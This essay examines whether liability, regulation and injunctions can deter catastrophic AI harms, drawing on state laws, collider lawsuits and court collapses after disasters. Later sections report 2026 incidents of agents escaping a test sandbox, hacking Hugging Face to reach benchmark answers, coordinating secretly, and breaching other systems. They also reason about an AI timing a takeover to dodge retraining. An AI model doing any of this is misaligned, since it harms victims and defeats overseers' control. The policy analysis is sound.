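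Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters because a dangerous system could do harm before any customer uses it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

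New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

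Both states can impose penalties before anybody is hurt. In California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to publish or follow the plan or making a false statement about catastrophic risk. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its original bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. If the developer in the running example skipped a promised security measure costing $200 million and had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. A fine of $1 million is a millionth of what the developer is worth. It might be enough to make the developer file a report on time, since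 filing costs little, and bad publicity could add to the deterrent.

Neither law sets a level of safety, which is the larger limitation. A developer writes its own plan, so it can avoid breaking the plan by promising less. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury or amounts to a catastrophe under the law's definition. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without causing any harm, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state would therefore never hear of some near misses that a regulator would want to learn from.

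### What regulators would have to know

Weil replies to supporters of regulation that officials have to estimate the same risks as juries, but earlier and with less evidence. He expects even capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules that are clearly worth their cost would add little, because developers liable for harm would follow the same practices anyway.

He also argues that rules are good at spreading known safety measures but bad at producing new ones. An official can require every developer to run a standard test, but can't order somebody to invent a better one. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to keep looking for better safety measures.

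Viscusi and Zeckhauser are just as pessimistic about officials. They point out that engineers who understand a dangerous technology can usually earn much more in industry, that politicians and companies press regulators to be lenient, and that the BP spill happened in a regulated industry. Yet they would have the government set the tax and the minimum financial requirements, which requires much the same knowledge.

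The comparison with juries is fair when a near miss comes first. Without one, the later and better evidence never arrives, because no jury can meet after an extinction. An early estimate based on poor evidence is then the only one that can affect what the developer does. Weil's belief that liable developers would adopt the worthwhile measures anyway similarly leaves out measures that prevent only extinction.

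Weil accepts a role for rules where liability clearly fails. A developer may be unable to protect its models from a foreign intelligence service, however much it expects to pay in damages, so he would consider security rules combined with direct help from the government. He also sees a case for regulating the release of model weights, because courts could not hold a company liable for speeding up a reckless rival. He concedes that both lawsuits and regulation become much less effective if a government takes over AI development.

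### The suits to stop particle colliders

A plaintiff can get an injunction from a willing judge without a new law or a regulator. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that if the people in danger understand the risk and have a legal right to be free of it, they can probably shut the activity down, because the company could not afford to compensate them for the expected loss. The best-known attempts to prevent a global catastrophe by injunction were lawsuits over particle colliders, and US courts dismissed them without deciding whether the colliders were dangerous.

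In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European research organisation CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched. Wagner had earlier failed to stop a smaller collider on Long Island. The two men argued that American officials had broken the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the government to study the environmental effects of major federal actions.

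The federal district court dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it, so the judge held that the project was not a major federal action and that the court had no jurisdiction. In August 2010, when the machine had already been colliding particles for months, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, and added that an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN.

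Neither court had to decide whether the fear was reasonable. Physicists had good evidence that it wasn't, since cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions throughout the history of the universe. But the same grounds for dismissal would have applied to a well-founded fear. Someone who correctly predicts a one in 1,000 chance of extinction has not yet suffered any harm, and if the extinction happens, they will not be alive to sue.

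In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge should have done if the case had gone ahead. The usual economic test gives an alarming answer. Posner set it out as a judge in 1986, in a dispute between a hospital supplier and a manufacturer. A judge should grant a temporary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly agrees. Suppose that stopping a release would cost a developer $20 billion and that the release has a one in a million chance of causing extinction. If the judge counts the expected loss to everyone, Hp is $80 billion, and the plaintiff needs only a 20% chance of winning. If the risk is 0.1%, a chance of about one in 4,000 is enough.

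On this test, almost anyone who claimed that an activity could end the world could stop it. Judges who ignored all such claims would never stop a real danger, but they lack the expertise to resolve the physics themselves. Johnson suggested that they instead examine the people making the safety case. They could ask whether the experts had an interest in the outcome, whether the theory was well established and whether earlier reassurances had proved wrong. At CERN, physicists first argued that the collider could not make black holes, and later that any it did make would be harmless. Almost everyone qualified to judge the danger also had a professional interest in the experiment.

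### The suit to stop frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to halt development of the most advanced AI models. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

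They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- AI systems that improve themselves repeatedly
- the development of AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
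- the release of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the release of systems that hack into other people's computers
- the release of systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. They want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

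The nonprofits' suit avoids some of the problems that ended the collider case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff who has lost money or property can ask for an injunction, though not damages. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, provided that the organisation spent it on protecting its existing mission and not on the lawsuit. The nonprofits may therefore get into court because of a small past loss, even though their main fear is about the future. They are also suing the companies that build the systems, whereas Sancho and Wagner needed an order against a government that did not run the collider.

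Their evidence also differs, because CERN's physicists insisted that the collider was safe, while AI executives have publicly warned that their technology could be disastrous. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". It also cites the warning about insurance in a later version of Anthropic's share filing, which the plaintiffs take to mean that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, described the October warning more narrowly, as concerning the capacity of any single insurer.

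These statements help show that the fear is reasonable, but not that a particular model is dangerous enough to ban. Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do with it. American judges have traditionally refused to stop a threatened nuisance unless harm is highly probable, and a risk of one in 1,000 would fail that test however bad the outcome. The nonprofits point to past cyberattacks and other misconduct by AI agents, which are easier to prove. A judge convinced only by those incidents might order better containment rather than a halt to development.

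California judges can also decline to issue an order under this law if it would involve them in complex economic policy, and a ban on new models from five of the largest AI developers fits that description. Even a complete victory would not bind developers elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by 13 November.

Some states have asked for narrower orders. In September 2026 Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over harm to users, asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Either order would work much like a regulator's licence, and the judge would have to decide who was qualified to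 check that the company had met the condition.

Lawsuits can also discourage caution. Bot Mutiny, citing a CBS News report, describes another case in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Weil has suggested exempting developers from competition law for some purposes so that they could legally agree to be careful.

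## How much destruction would end a legal system

If no rule, charge or court order prevents a disaster, the threat of damages still matters as long as some court would survive to award them. No court would survive human extinction. For smaller disasters, it is much less clear where harm that would bankrupt the responsible party becomes harm that would end the courts, and how many of these disasters liability can still discourage depends on where that boundary lies.

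### Four ways for a court to fail

The simplest way for a court to fail is for nobody to be alive to run it or bring a case. This failure is permanent and is the only kind that depends solely on the number of deaths.

A court can also fail when people survive, if the judges have died or fled, the records are under water, or there are no police to carry out its orders. Survivors can repair this, so the important factors are how long repair takes and who is left to help.

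In other cases the courts are intact but the defendant is too powerful for anyone to enforce a judgment. Rwanda before 1994 had 146 local courts, 12 district courts, four appeal courts and a court of final appeal, with about 600 magistrates whose careers and postings the government controlled. According to the International Crisis Group's 1999 report *Five Years After the Genocide in Rwanda*, none of the country's political massacres before the genocide had led to legal proceedings. A developer whose systems ran a country's army or economy, or an AI system that had escaped human control, might be just as safe from that country's judges. Neither would have to kill anyone to gain that power, so a disaster can leave courts unable to impose liability while destroying very little.

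Finally, a disaster may leave a court open and able to enforce its orders but change the standards by which people would judge the disaster. A company then cannot predict what it would owe.

### When the standards change with the disaster

This last idea comes from *Transformative Torts*, a 1988 note by Sommer in the Yale Law Journal. Sommer used the term for cases so momentous that deciding them forces a change in the community standards a court would use to decide them. Juries rely on such standards when they ask what a reasonable person would have done, or what an injury is worth. An ordinary verdict hardly affects these standards, but in a transformative case the court looks for them in a community that is waiting for the court to set them.

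Sommer's main example is the suit by Vietnam veterans against eight chemical companies that made Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military had used to clear jungle. The judge thought the claim probably had no scientific basis, yet he pushed the companies into a $180 million settlement. Many of the veterans wanted public recognition more than money, and the settlement did not satisfy them. Sommer concluded that courts in such cases should try to reconcile victims, wrongdoers and society, but that legislatures are usually better at this. A legislature might take over the company, pay the victims from public funds or do nothing.

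A disaster can do enormous damage without changing public values much. Asbestos did, because people litigated it in many small trials over many years and no single verdict had much effect. An AI catastrophe would be closer to a nuclear accident, which Sommer expected to shape public values all at once.

Sommer argued in a footnote that deterrence is "meaningless" if nobody can predict the values people will hold after the event. That is too strong, because a company can respond to an uncertain penalty as long as it has some idea of the average. But the uncertainty does weaken deterrence when the harm is larger than the company's assets. Suppose that after the $5 trillion disaster in the running example, there is a 50% chance that politicians would rescue the developer and a 50% chance that a court would take all its assets. The developer's expected liability falls from $1 billion to $500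 million. A harsher penalty from an angrier public could not make up the difference, because the developer has only $1 trillion to lose.

The effect may be worse under a negligence rule, which motivates companies to take care by protecting them from liability if they take enough. Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion in assets chose the advanced safety programme because it cost $50 million and removed all liability, while the basic one cost $60 million in total. Suppose there is an even chance that a jury would find the developer negligent after a catastrophe however careful it had been. The advanced programme leaves a 0.5% chance of an accident, so it now carries an expected loss of $12.5 million. That raises its total cost to $62.5 million, which makes the basic programme once again the cheaper of the two.

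Weaver and Kysar (2017), in *Courting Disaster*, also look beyond physical damage. Writing about climate change, they describe catastrophe as the overturning of a legal and moral order, when people lose faith that the world has rules about right and wrong. They borrow the terms "denial" and "nihilism" for two ways judges respond. Judges in denial treat the catastrophe as an ordinary injustice and share out the blame as usual, while nihilist judges decide that the event is beyond the law. They think judges should do neither, and should let the law develop by addressing the merits of such cases.

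Both works discuss the flood of February 1972, when a coal company's waste dam collapsed above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing 125 people and leaving more than 4,000 homeless. The parent company, Pittston, called it an act of God. About 625 survivors sued for $52 million, and after more than two years Pittston settled for $13.5 million. Weaver and Kysar consider this a poor answer to the destruction of whole villages. Sommer thought the plaintiffs seemed satisfied, and he did not count the case as transformative because the flood changed the valley's values but not the nation's.

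The company paid, which is what matters for deterrence. The flood had destroyed a community, but the survivors could sue in a federal court outside the valley. Weaver and Kysar similarly assume that a catastrophe suspends the normal legal order "only temporarily", because people expect the existing authorities to restore it. They therefore explain why a surviving court might refuse to hold an AI developer liable, but say little about a collapse that the authorities do not survive.

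### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005. It killed about 1,500 people, well under 1% of those in its path, but drove most residents out of the city. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that in November the city had about a fifth of its earlier population. It had no functioning courthouse and too few residents to form juries.

*Washed Away?* (Roman, Irazola and Osborne, 2007) traces what happened to each part of the criminal justice system in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Floodwater soaked the evidence from more than 3,000 cases. The district attorney's office went from 92 prosecutors to 55, and the public defenders were down to six lawyers. For two months a magistrate held bail hearings in a bus station that also served as the jail. The criminal courthouse was shut for nine months and partly reopened on 1 June 2006. By then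 it had a backlog of about 5,000 cases, and only seven of its twelve courtrooms were usable, according to JURIST's *New Orleans criminal court reopens nine months after Katrina* (2006).

Much of the harm fell on people in jail. Garrett and Tetlow (2006), in *Criminal Justice Collapse*, found that 8,000 people, most of them poor and charged with minor offences such as public drunkenness, stayed in state prisons indefinitely while the courts were shut after Hurricane Katrina. They blame long neglect as well as the storm, and say the crisis continued for months after the system should have recovered. In 2006, about 3,000 defendants were released because prosecutors missed the legal deadline for filing charges, compared with roughly 180 in each of 2003 and 2004.

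Even so, the legal system had not ended. According to the ABA Journal's *After Katrina*, criminal judges borrowed federal courtrooms from mid-December 2005. The Louisiana Supreme Court returned to its own building that month. The storm closed particular buildings but left the state and federal governments in place.

The clearest example of a company paying for harm comes from this disaster. At Murphy Oil's refinery near the city, the flood lifted an oil tank off its foundation, and about 25,000 barrels leaked into the surrounding neighbourhoods. Homeowners sued in federal court before the end of the year. On 30 January 2007, 17 months after the storm, a judge approved a $330 million settlement with about 6,000 of them, according to Claims Journal (2007). The total included $83 million in compensation and $51 million in cleanup costs that Murphy had already paid, according to Liskow & Lewis'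 *Murphy Oil Spill Class Settlement Approved* (2007).

People who sought compensation from the federal government for the flood itself got nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit over Katrina levee breaks tossed* reported that residents, businesses and public bodies filed about 489,000 claims over the failed levees, for trillions of dollars in total. The judge found that the Army Corps of Engineers had not protected the city, but a 1928 statute made the government immune when flood-control projects failed. He later held the Corps liable for poor maintenance of a shipping channel, but an appeals court overturned that ruling. Insurance Journal's *Louisiana Judge Ends Katrina Flooding Lawsuits Against Feds* (2013) reported that he dismissed the remaining cases and a suit against a contractor in December 2013.

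The levee cases failed even though the courts were working, because the defendant had written itself an exemption from liability. This is a peaceful example of a defendant too powerful to sue. Legislators could give an AI developer the same protection if they decided, before or after a disaster, that the country could not do without the company.

### Rwanda after the genocide

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed between 800,000 and a million people, more than a tenth of the population. Human Rights Watch found that 237 of the about 600 judges in office before April were available to resume work in August, and only 53 of those sat in courts that could try serious crimes. The International Crisis Group counted 19 lawyers left in the country. The new justice minister had a staff of four and a building without windowpanes, telephones or paper.

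Rwanda's courts took about two years to start working again after the 1994 genocide. Peace Accords Matrix's *Judiciary Reform* describes them as operational in 1996, when the government also created special courts for genocide cases. By early 1999 these special courts had tried more than 900 people. Another 125,000 were in detention, and the International Crisis Group calculated that trying them all would take 160 years at that rate. The government turned to gacaca, a system of community assemblies that eventually tried more than a million people.

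Rwanda shows that a legal system can lose three-fifths of its judges and still hold a very large number of people responsible. But nearly all of them faced prison or, in the early years, execution. Rwanda's 1996 genocide law provided for damages without criminal punishment only in the least serious category of cases, those about property. The separate United Nations tribunal in Tanzania could try only individuals. It convicted two founders of a radio station that had encouraged the killing, but it could not make the company that owned the station pay.

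### Cambodia after the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died, around a quarter of the population. The regime set out to destroy the country's institutions, and for almost four years there were no ordinary courts. International Bridges to Justice, a charity that trains defence lawyers, says Cambodia had only 10 lawyers left in 1994. The charity has reason to choose a striking figure, but even a much larger number would be very few lawyers for a population of about 10 million.

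The new, Vietnamese-installed government quickly held the first trial. In August 1979 its tribunal convicted the Khmer Rouge leader, Pol Pot, and his foreign minister, Ieng Sary, of genocide. The trial lasted five days and lacked basic legal protections, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Both men were still at large, so nobody could carry out the death sentences. Pol Pot died in 1998 without serving a sentence for the genocide.

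A court run jointly by Cambodia and the United Nations began work in 2006. It delivered its first verdict in 2010, 31 years after the Khmer Rouge fell, against the head of a prison where more than 12,000 people had died. It convicted three people in total. Victims could take part in the trials, but the court could not award them individual damages. There were also almost no companies to sue, because the Khmer Rouge had abolished private business and money.

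### England during the Black Death

Plague killed between a third and a half of the English population in 1348 and 1349, a larger share than died in Rwanda or Cambodia. The king's main courts at Westminster closed for only one term, in the summer of 1349, and reopened in the autumn.

The Black Death killed at least a third of England's population. Nobody was liable for it, since nobody had caused it, but the courts soon had more work than before. The government froze wages in June 1349, and judges fined workers who demanded more. The historian Robert Palmer, in *English Law in the Age of the Black Death* (1993), argued that royal courts also began to hold people such as surgeons, carriers and innkeepers liable for careless work, because the government wanted everyone to meet their obligations while labour was scarce. If he is right, the plague made tort law stronger.

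### Why the number of deaths is a poor guide

| Disaster | Share of people killed | Interruption to the courts | Who was later held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 2005 | well under 1% | nine months for the criminal courthouse | one oil company, for $330 million |
| Rwanda, 1994 | more than 10% | about two years | more than a million individuals |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | about 25% | almost four years | a few leaders and officials, most of them decades later |
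| England, 1348–49 | a third to a half | one term of the main royal courts | nobody for the plague; workers for breaking wage laws |

The English courts lost the most people but were closed for the shortest time. Plague did not damage the government, the law books or the buildings. In Cambodia the government was destroying the legal system, and in New Orleans the flood drove survivors out of the city. An AI catastrophe that damaged communications, records and the government could therefore harm the courts more than one that killed far more people.

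These cases suggest that courts could still impose liability after disasters much larger than one that would bankrupt a developer. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would bankrupt a developer worth $1 trillion. The United States has about 340 million people, so losing the same share of its population as Rwanda did would mean more than 34 million deaths. If US courts recovered as Rwanda's did, disasters that bankrupt the developer but leave courts able to hold it liable would range from 100,000 deaths to tens of millions.

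But the exact boundary changes the developer's incentives less than one might expect, because a bankrupt company pays no more for a larger disaster. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of killing 30 million people. The expected loss to society is $300 billion. The developer's expected liability is $1 billion if the courts survive, a three-hundredth of the loss, and nothing if they fail.

### What delay does to the threat

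Courts that come back may come back late, and a company cares less about a payment in the distant future than about one next year. Economists handle this with a discount rate. At 7% a year, a company is indifferent between paying $1 now and $1.07 in a year's time. A judgment of J that it pays after t years is worth

J / (1.07)^t

to it today. The table applies this to a $1 trillion judgment and to the developer's expected liability for the bankrupting harm, which has a 0.1% chance of happening.

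| Delay before payment | Value today of a $1 trillion judgment | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| 17 months, as in the Murphy Oil settlement | $909 billion | $909 million |
| 8 years, about as long as the levee suits lasted | $582 billion | $582 million |
| 30 years, about as long as Cambodia waited for a verdict from the joint court | $131 billion | $131 million |

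A delay of a year or two hardly matters, but a 30-year delay removes almost nine-tenths of the threat. Without delay, the developer would pay up to $1.05 billion for the shared precaution that halves all three risks. If it expected a 30-year wait after the bankrupting harm and no wait after the smaller accident, it would pay at most about $616 million, including $500 million from its own interest in avoiding extinction. Delay matters less at a lower discount rate. At 3%, a $1 trillion judgment 30 years away would still be worth $412 billion.

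Courts often add interest to a late judgment, which can cancel the effect of delay for a company that can afford it. A company that already owes everything it has cannot pay the interest. Its assets might grow during the delay, and at 7% a year for 30 years, a court could collect $7.6 trillion and the threat would be as strong as if there were no delay. But the owners would have to leave all their money in the company for those 30 years with a ruinous lawsuit approaching, and they would be more likely to pay it out to themselves.

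The defendant may also disappear. Pol Pot died before the joint court opened, and companies can disappear more easily than people, by closing, merging or selling their assets. If the developer had a 3% chance each year of disappearing this way, it would have a 40% chance of still existing after 30 years. That would reduce the judgment's present value to about $53 billion, a twentieth of its nominal amount.

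### A collapse with nobody outside it

In the three modern cases, outsiders helped restore the law. More than 1,600 federal officers were in New Orleans by the end of the first week, and most of the officials Roman and colleagues interviewed said that nobody could have restored order without federal support. In Rwanda, the International Crisis Group wrote that rebuilding the courts depended "entirely" on money from abroad. In Cambodia, Vietnam's army removed the Khmer Rouge, and foreign donors helped pay for the court that eventually tried its leaders. We can't infer from these cases how long the courts would have stayed shut if every other country had been in the same condition.

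Fourteenth-century England comes closest to testing whether courts can recover without outside help, because the plague had struck its neighbours too. Its courts recovered within months. But most people then grew food close to where they lived, and a court needed little more than a judge, a clerk and some parchment. Modern courts rely on electricity, computer records, banks and paid police. A worldwide disaster could remove all of these at once, and the survivors would have more urgent things to repair than courts.

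They would also find it hard to collect from a company. Murphy Oil could pay because most of its wealth lay outside the flooded area, but after a worldwide collapse no company would have wealth outside the affected area.

In all the historical cases, someone eventually defeated the wrongdoers. Rwanda's courts could try the killers only after a rebel army had driven out the government responsible, and trials in Cambodia were possible only after an invasion. If an AI system caused the collapse and kept control afterwards, it might prevent anyone from setting up a court.

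A developer deciding whether to release a system would therefore have little reason to fear liability after a worldwide collapse. In the earlier example, a release has a 0.1% chance of killing a billion people and ending every legal system. Under the generous assumption of a 10% chance that a court returns after 30 years and finds the developer able to pay $1 trillion, the developer's expected liability would rise from zero to about $13 million at a 7% discount rate. The expected loss is $10 trillion.

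## Whether smaller AI harms would come first and reach court

The threat of damages after a worldwide collapse has almost no deterrent effect, so liability can discourage disasters of that size only through smaller cases that come first. Near-miss damages and ordinary lawsuits both depend on such cases. For either to work, somebody has to notice the incident, trace it to a developer and have a legal right to sue, and the developer has to expect such a suit when it decides what to build.

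### Reasons to expect near misses

Hanson expects many near misses for each disaster because an AI takeover requires so many things to go wrong together. If each of the eight conditions in his liability formula independently has the same probability p of holding, then for every system that meets all eight, 8(1 − p)/p systems meet exactly seven. The formula multiplies by eight because any one of the eight conditions could be the one that fails.

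| Probability of each condition | Systems that meet seven, for each that meets all eight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

When each condition is rare, near misses greatly outnumber complete disasters, as Hanson expects. Once most systems meet most of the conditions, complete disasters become more common than near misses. Near misses are also rarer if the conditions tend to occur together, which seems likely, because a system good at deceiving people is probably also good at stealing and resisting its owner. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for early, clumsy systems.

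Weil said on AXRP that liability can deter companies without many near misses. A company only has to think that a particular system would probably cause a near miss before it caused a catastrophe. If the threat of damages works well enough, the near miss never happens and the company never pays. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims don't sue and juries vary. Weil agreed that more would help, though he worried that this sounded callous towards the victims.

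He described two kinds of system that people would probably catch. One has narrow aims, like the system in his clinical-trial example, which might not care about getting caught once it had its results. The other attempts something more ambitious and fails. It might scam people on the internet to build up resources, and even take over the server it runs on, before engineers shut it down. Such a system might act too early because it expects its developer to retrain it and change its goals.

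### A system that waits

Filan worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Its chance of getting away with it depends on when it acts. If it attempts a takeover as soon as it has a 10% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that its first attempt fails and leaves survivors who can sue. If it waits until it has a 99% chance of success, the chance of such a failure is only 1%.

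The risk of being retrained gives the system a reason not to wait, but that risk has to be high to outweigh the benefit of waiting. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year if nobody changed its goals in the meantime. Waiting is the better plan unless the system's chance of lasting the year unchanged is below about 11%. Developers often replace their models, so the chance could be that low. But if the system expected its successor to have the same goals, it could leave the attempt to the successor.

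Weil answered that even if one dangerous system causes no near misses, a slightly different system probably would, and a developer can't be sure in advance which of the two it is building. This is a good answer when systems differ more or less at random. It is weaker when they differ in capability, because then the less capable systems cause the near misses and the more capable one causes the catastrophe. A developer whose latest model is clearly better than its last may reasonably conclude that there will be no more near misses.

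Some catastrophes might come without warning even if no AI system hid anything. A terrorist who uses a model to design a contagious virus could fail several times in a laboratory without hurting anybody. Nobody would have a legal claim over those failures, and the first success could cause a pandemic.

Weil did not deny any of this. He said he doesn't know how the probabilities of small and large harms are related, or whether some kinds of failure have no smaller version. He said that if people can be confident in advance that a certain kind of near miss is unlikely, they will want other policies for that danger.

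### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, incidents of the kind Weil had imagined began to come to light. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards and was measuring how well they could hack, using problems from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. On 11 July the models escaped their test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They then reached a database that held the benchmark's solutions.

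*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That fits Weil's description of a system with narrow aims. Agents that care mostly about a test score have little reason to stay hidden once they have what they need, unlike agents that want lasting power.

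OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face had worked out that the intruder was an AI system but didn't know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. Without that announcement, Hugging Face might have struggled to name a defendant.

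The attack compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, but nobody was physically hurt. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. Neither request was a lawsuit, and OpenAI had not agreed to either when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* later that month.

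The first suit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that OpenAI's agents had not hacked. On 29 September it sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, asking the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

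LASST also relies on a state law that took effect in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. That defence becomes more tempting the more an incident resembles a loss of control, so the rule matters for near misses in general. But the law doesn't make the developer strictly liable. The plaintiff still has to prove everything else, and the computer crime law covers only someone who acts "knowingly". LASST therefore has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, which OpenAI says it found out about afterwards.

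Hugging Face could still bring its own case. The computer crime law allows the owner of hacked computers to sue for compensation within three years. It also allows punitive damages, but only for wilful violations involving oppression, fraud or malice. Weil wants to abolish this kind of requirement.

### Other incidents in 2026

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The Hugging Face attack therefore had smaller predecessors, much as Hanson would expect, but they were useful as warnings only if someone noticed them in time.

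In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government responded by planning stricter rules.

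Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing to halt the development of advanced AI list several more incidents in their complaint, some involving Anthropic's models. They describe an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that the company's agents also attacked the company itself and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

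| Incident | Who was affected | Known harm | Who has sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | parts of its main systems compromised | LASST and California, but not Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | Australian government | unauthorised access, with minor direct effects | no suit reported from Australia |
| New Mexico library | a university | an attempted break-in | no suit reported from the university |
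| False police report | Philadelphia police | a false tip to investigate | no suit reported from the police |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | administrator access to critical systems | nobody, since OpenAI would have to sue itself |

The attack on OpenAI's own systems is probably the incident closest to what people fear, because a system trying to escape human control would start with the developer's computers. It also gives outsiders the weakest claim for damages. The other victims may have legal claims but lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

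Incidents that hurt people reach court much more readily. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). When hackers exposed the names and email addresses of thousands of OpenAI users in November 2025, a customer filed a class action by 1 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). Humans did the damage in both cases, so they are weaker evidence about whether a developer can control its systems.

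This pattern makes near-miss damages harder to use, because they need an incident that both resembles a catastrophe and gives someone a substantial claim. Suppose Hugging Face proved losses of $100 million, the value of the computing power it asked for, and a court allowed punitive damages of nine times that amount. On the figures used here, the $900 million would cover the expected loss from a one in 89 million risk of extinction. For a victim that lost $10,000, the same ratio would allow only $90,000.

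### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The case is the closest thing so far to a test of how courts will treat a near miss.

Bonta's two main legal claims are that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits are also using, partly by misleading the public about its safety measures, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's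 computing resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 19 cases it had published by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions.

The attorney general calls the attack foreseeable and rejects "rogue" AI as an explanation. A plaintiff in a negligence case would make the same argument. A developer that knows its models behave unpredictably can foresee some kind of escape without knowing the details.

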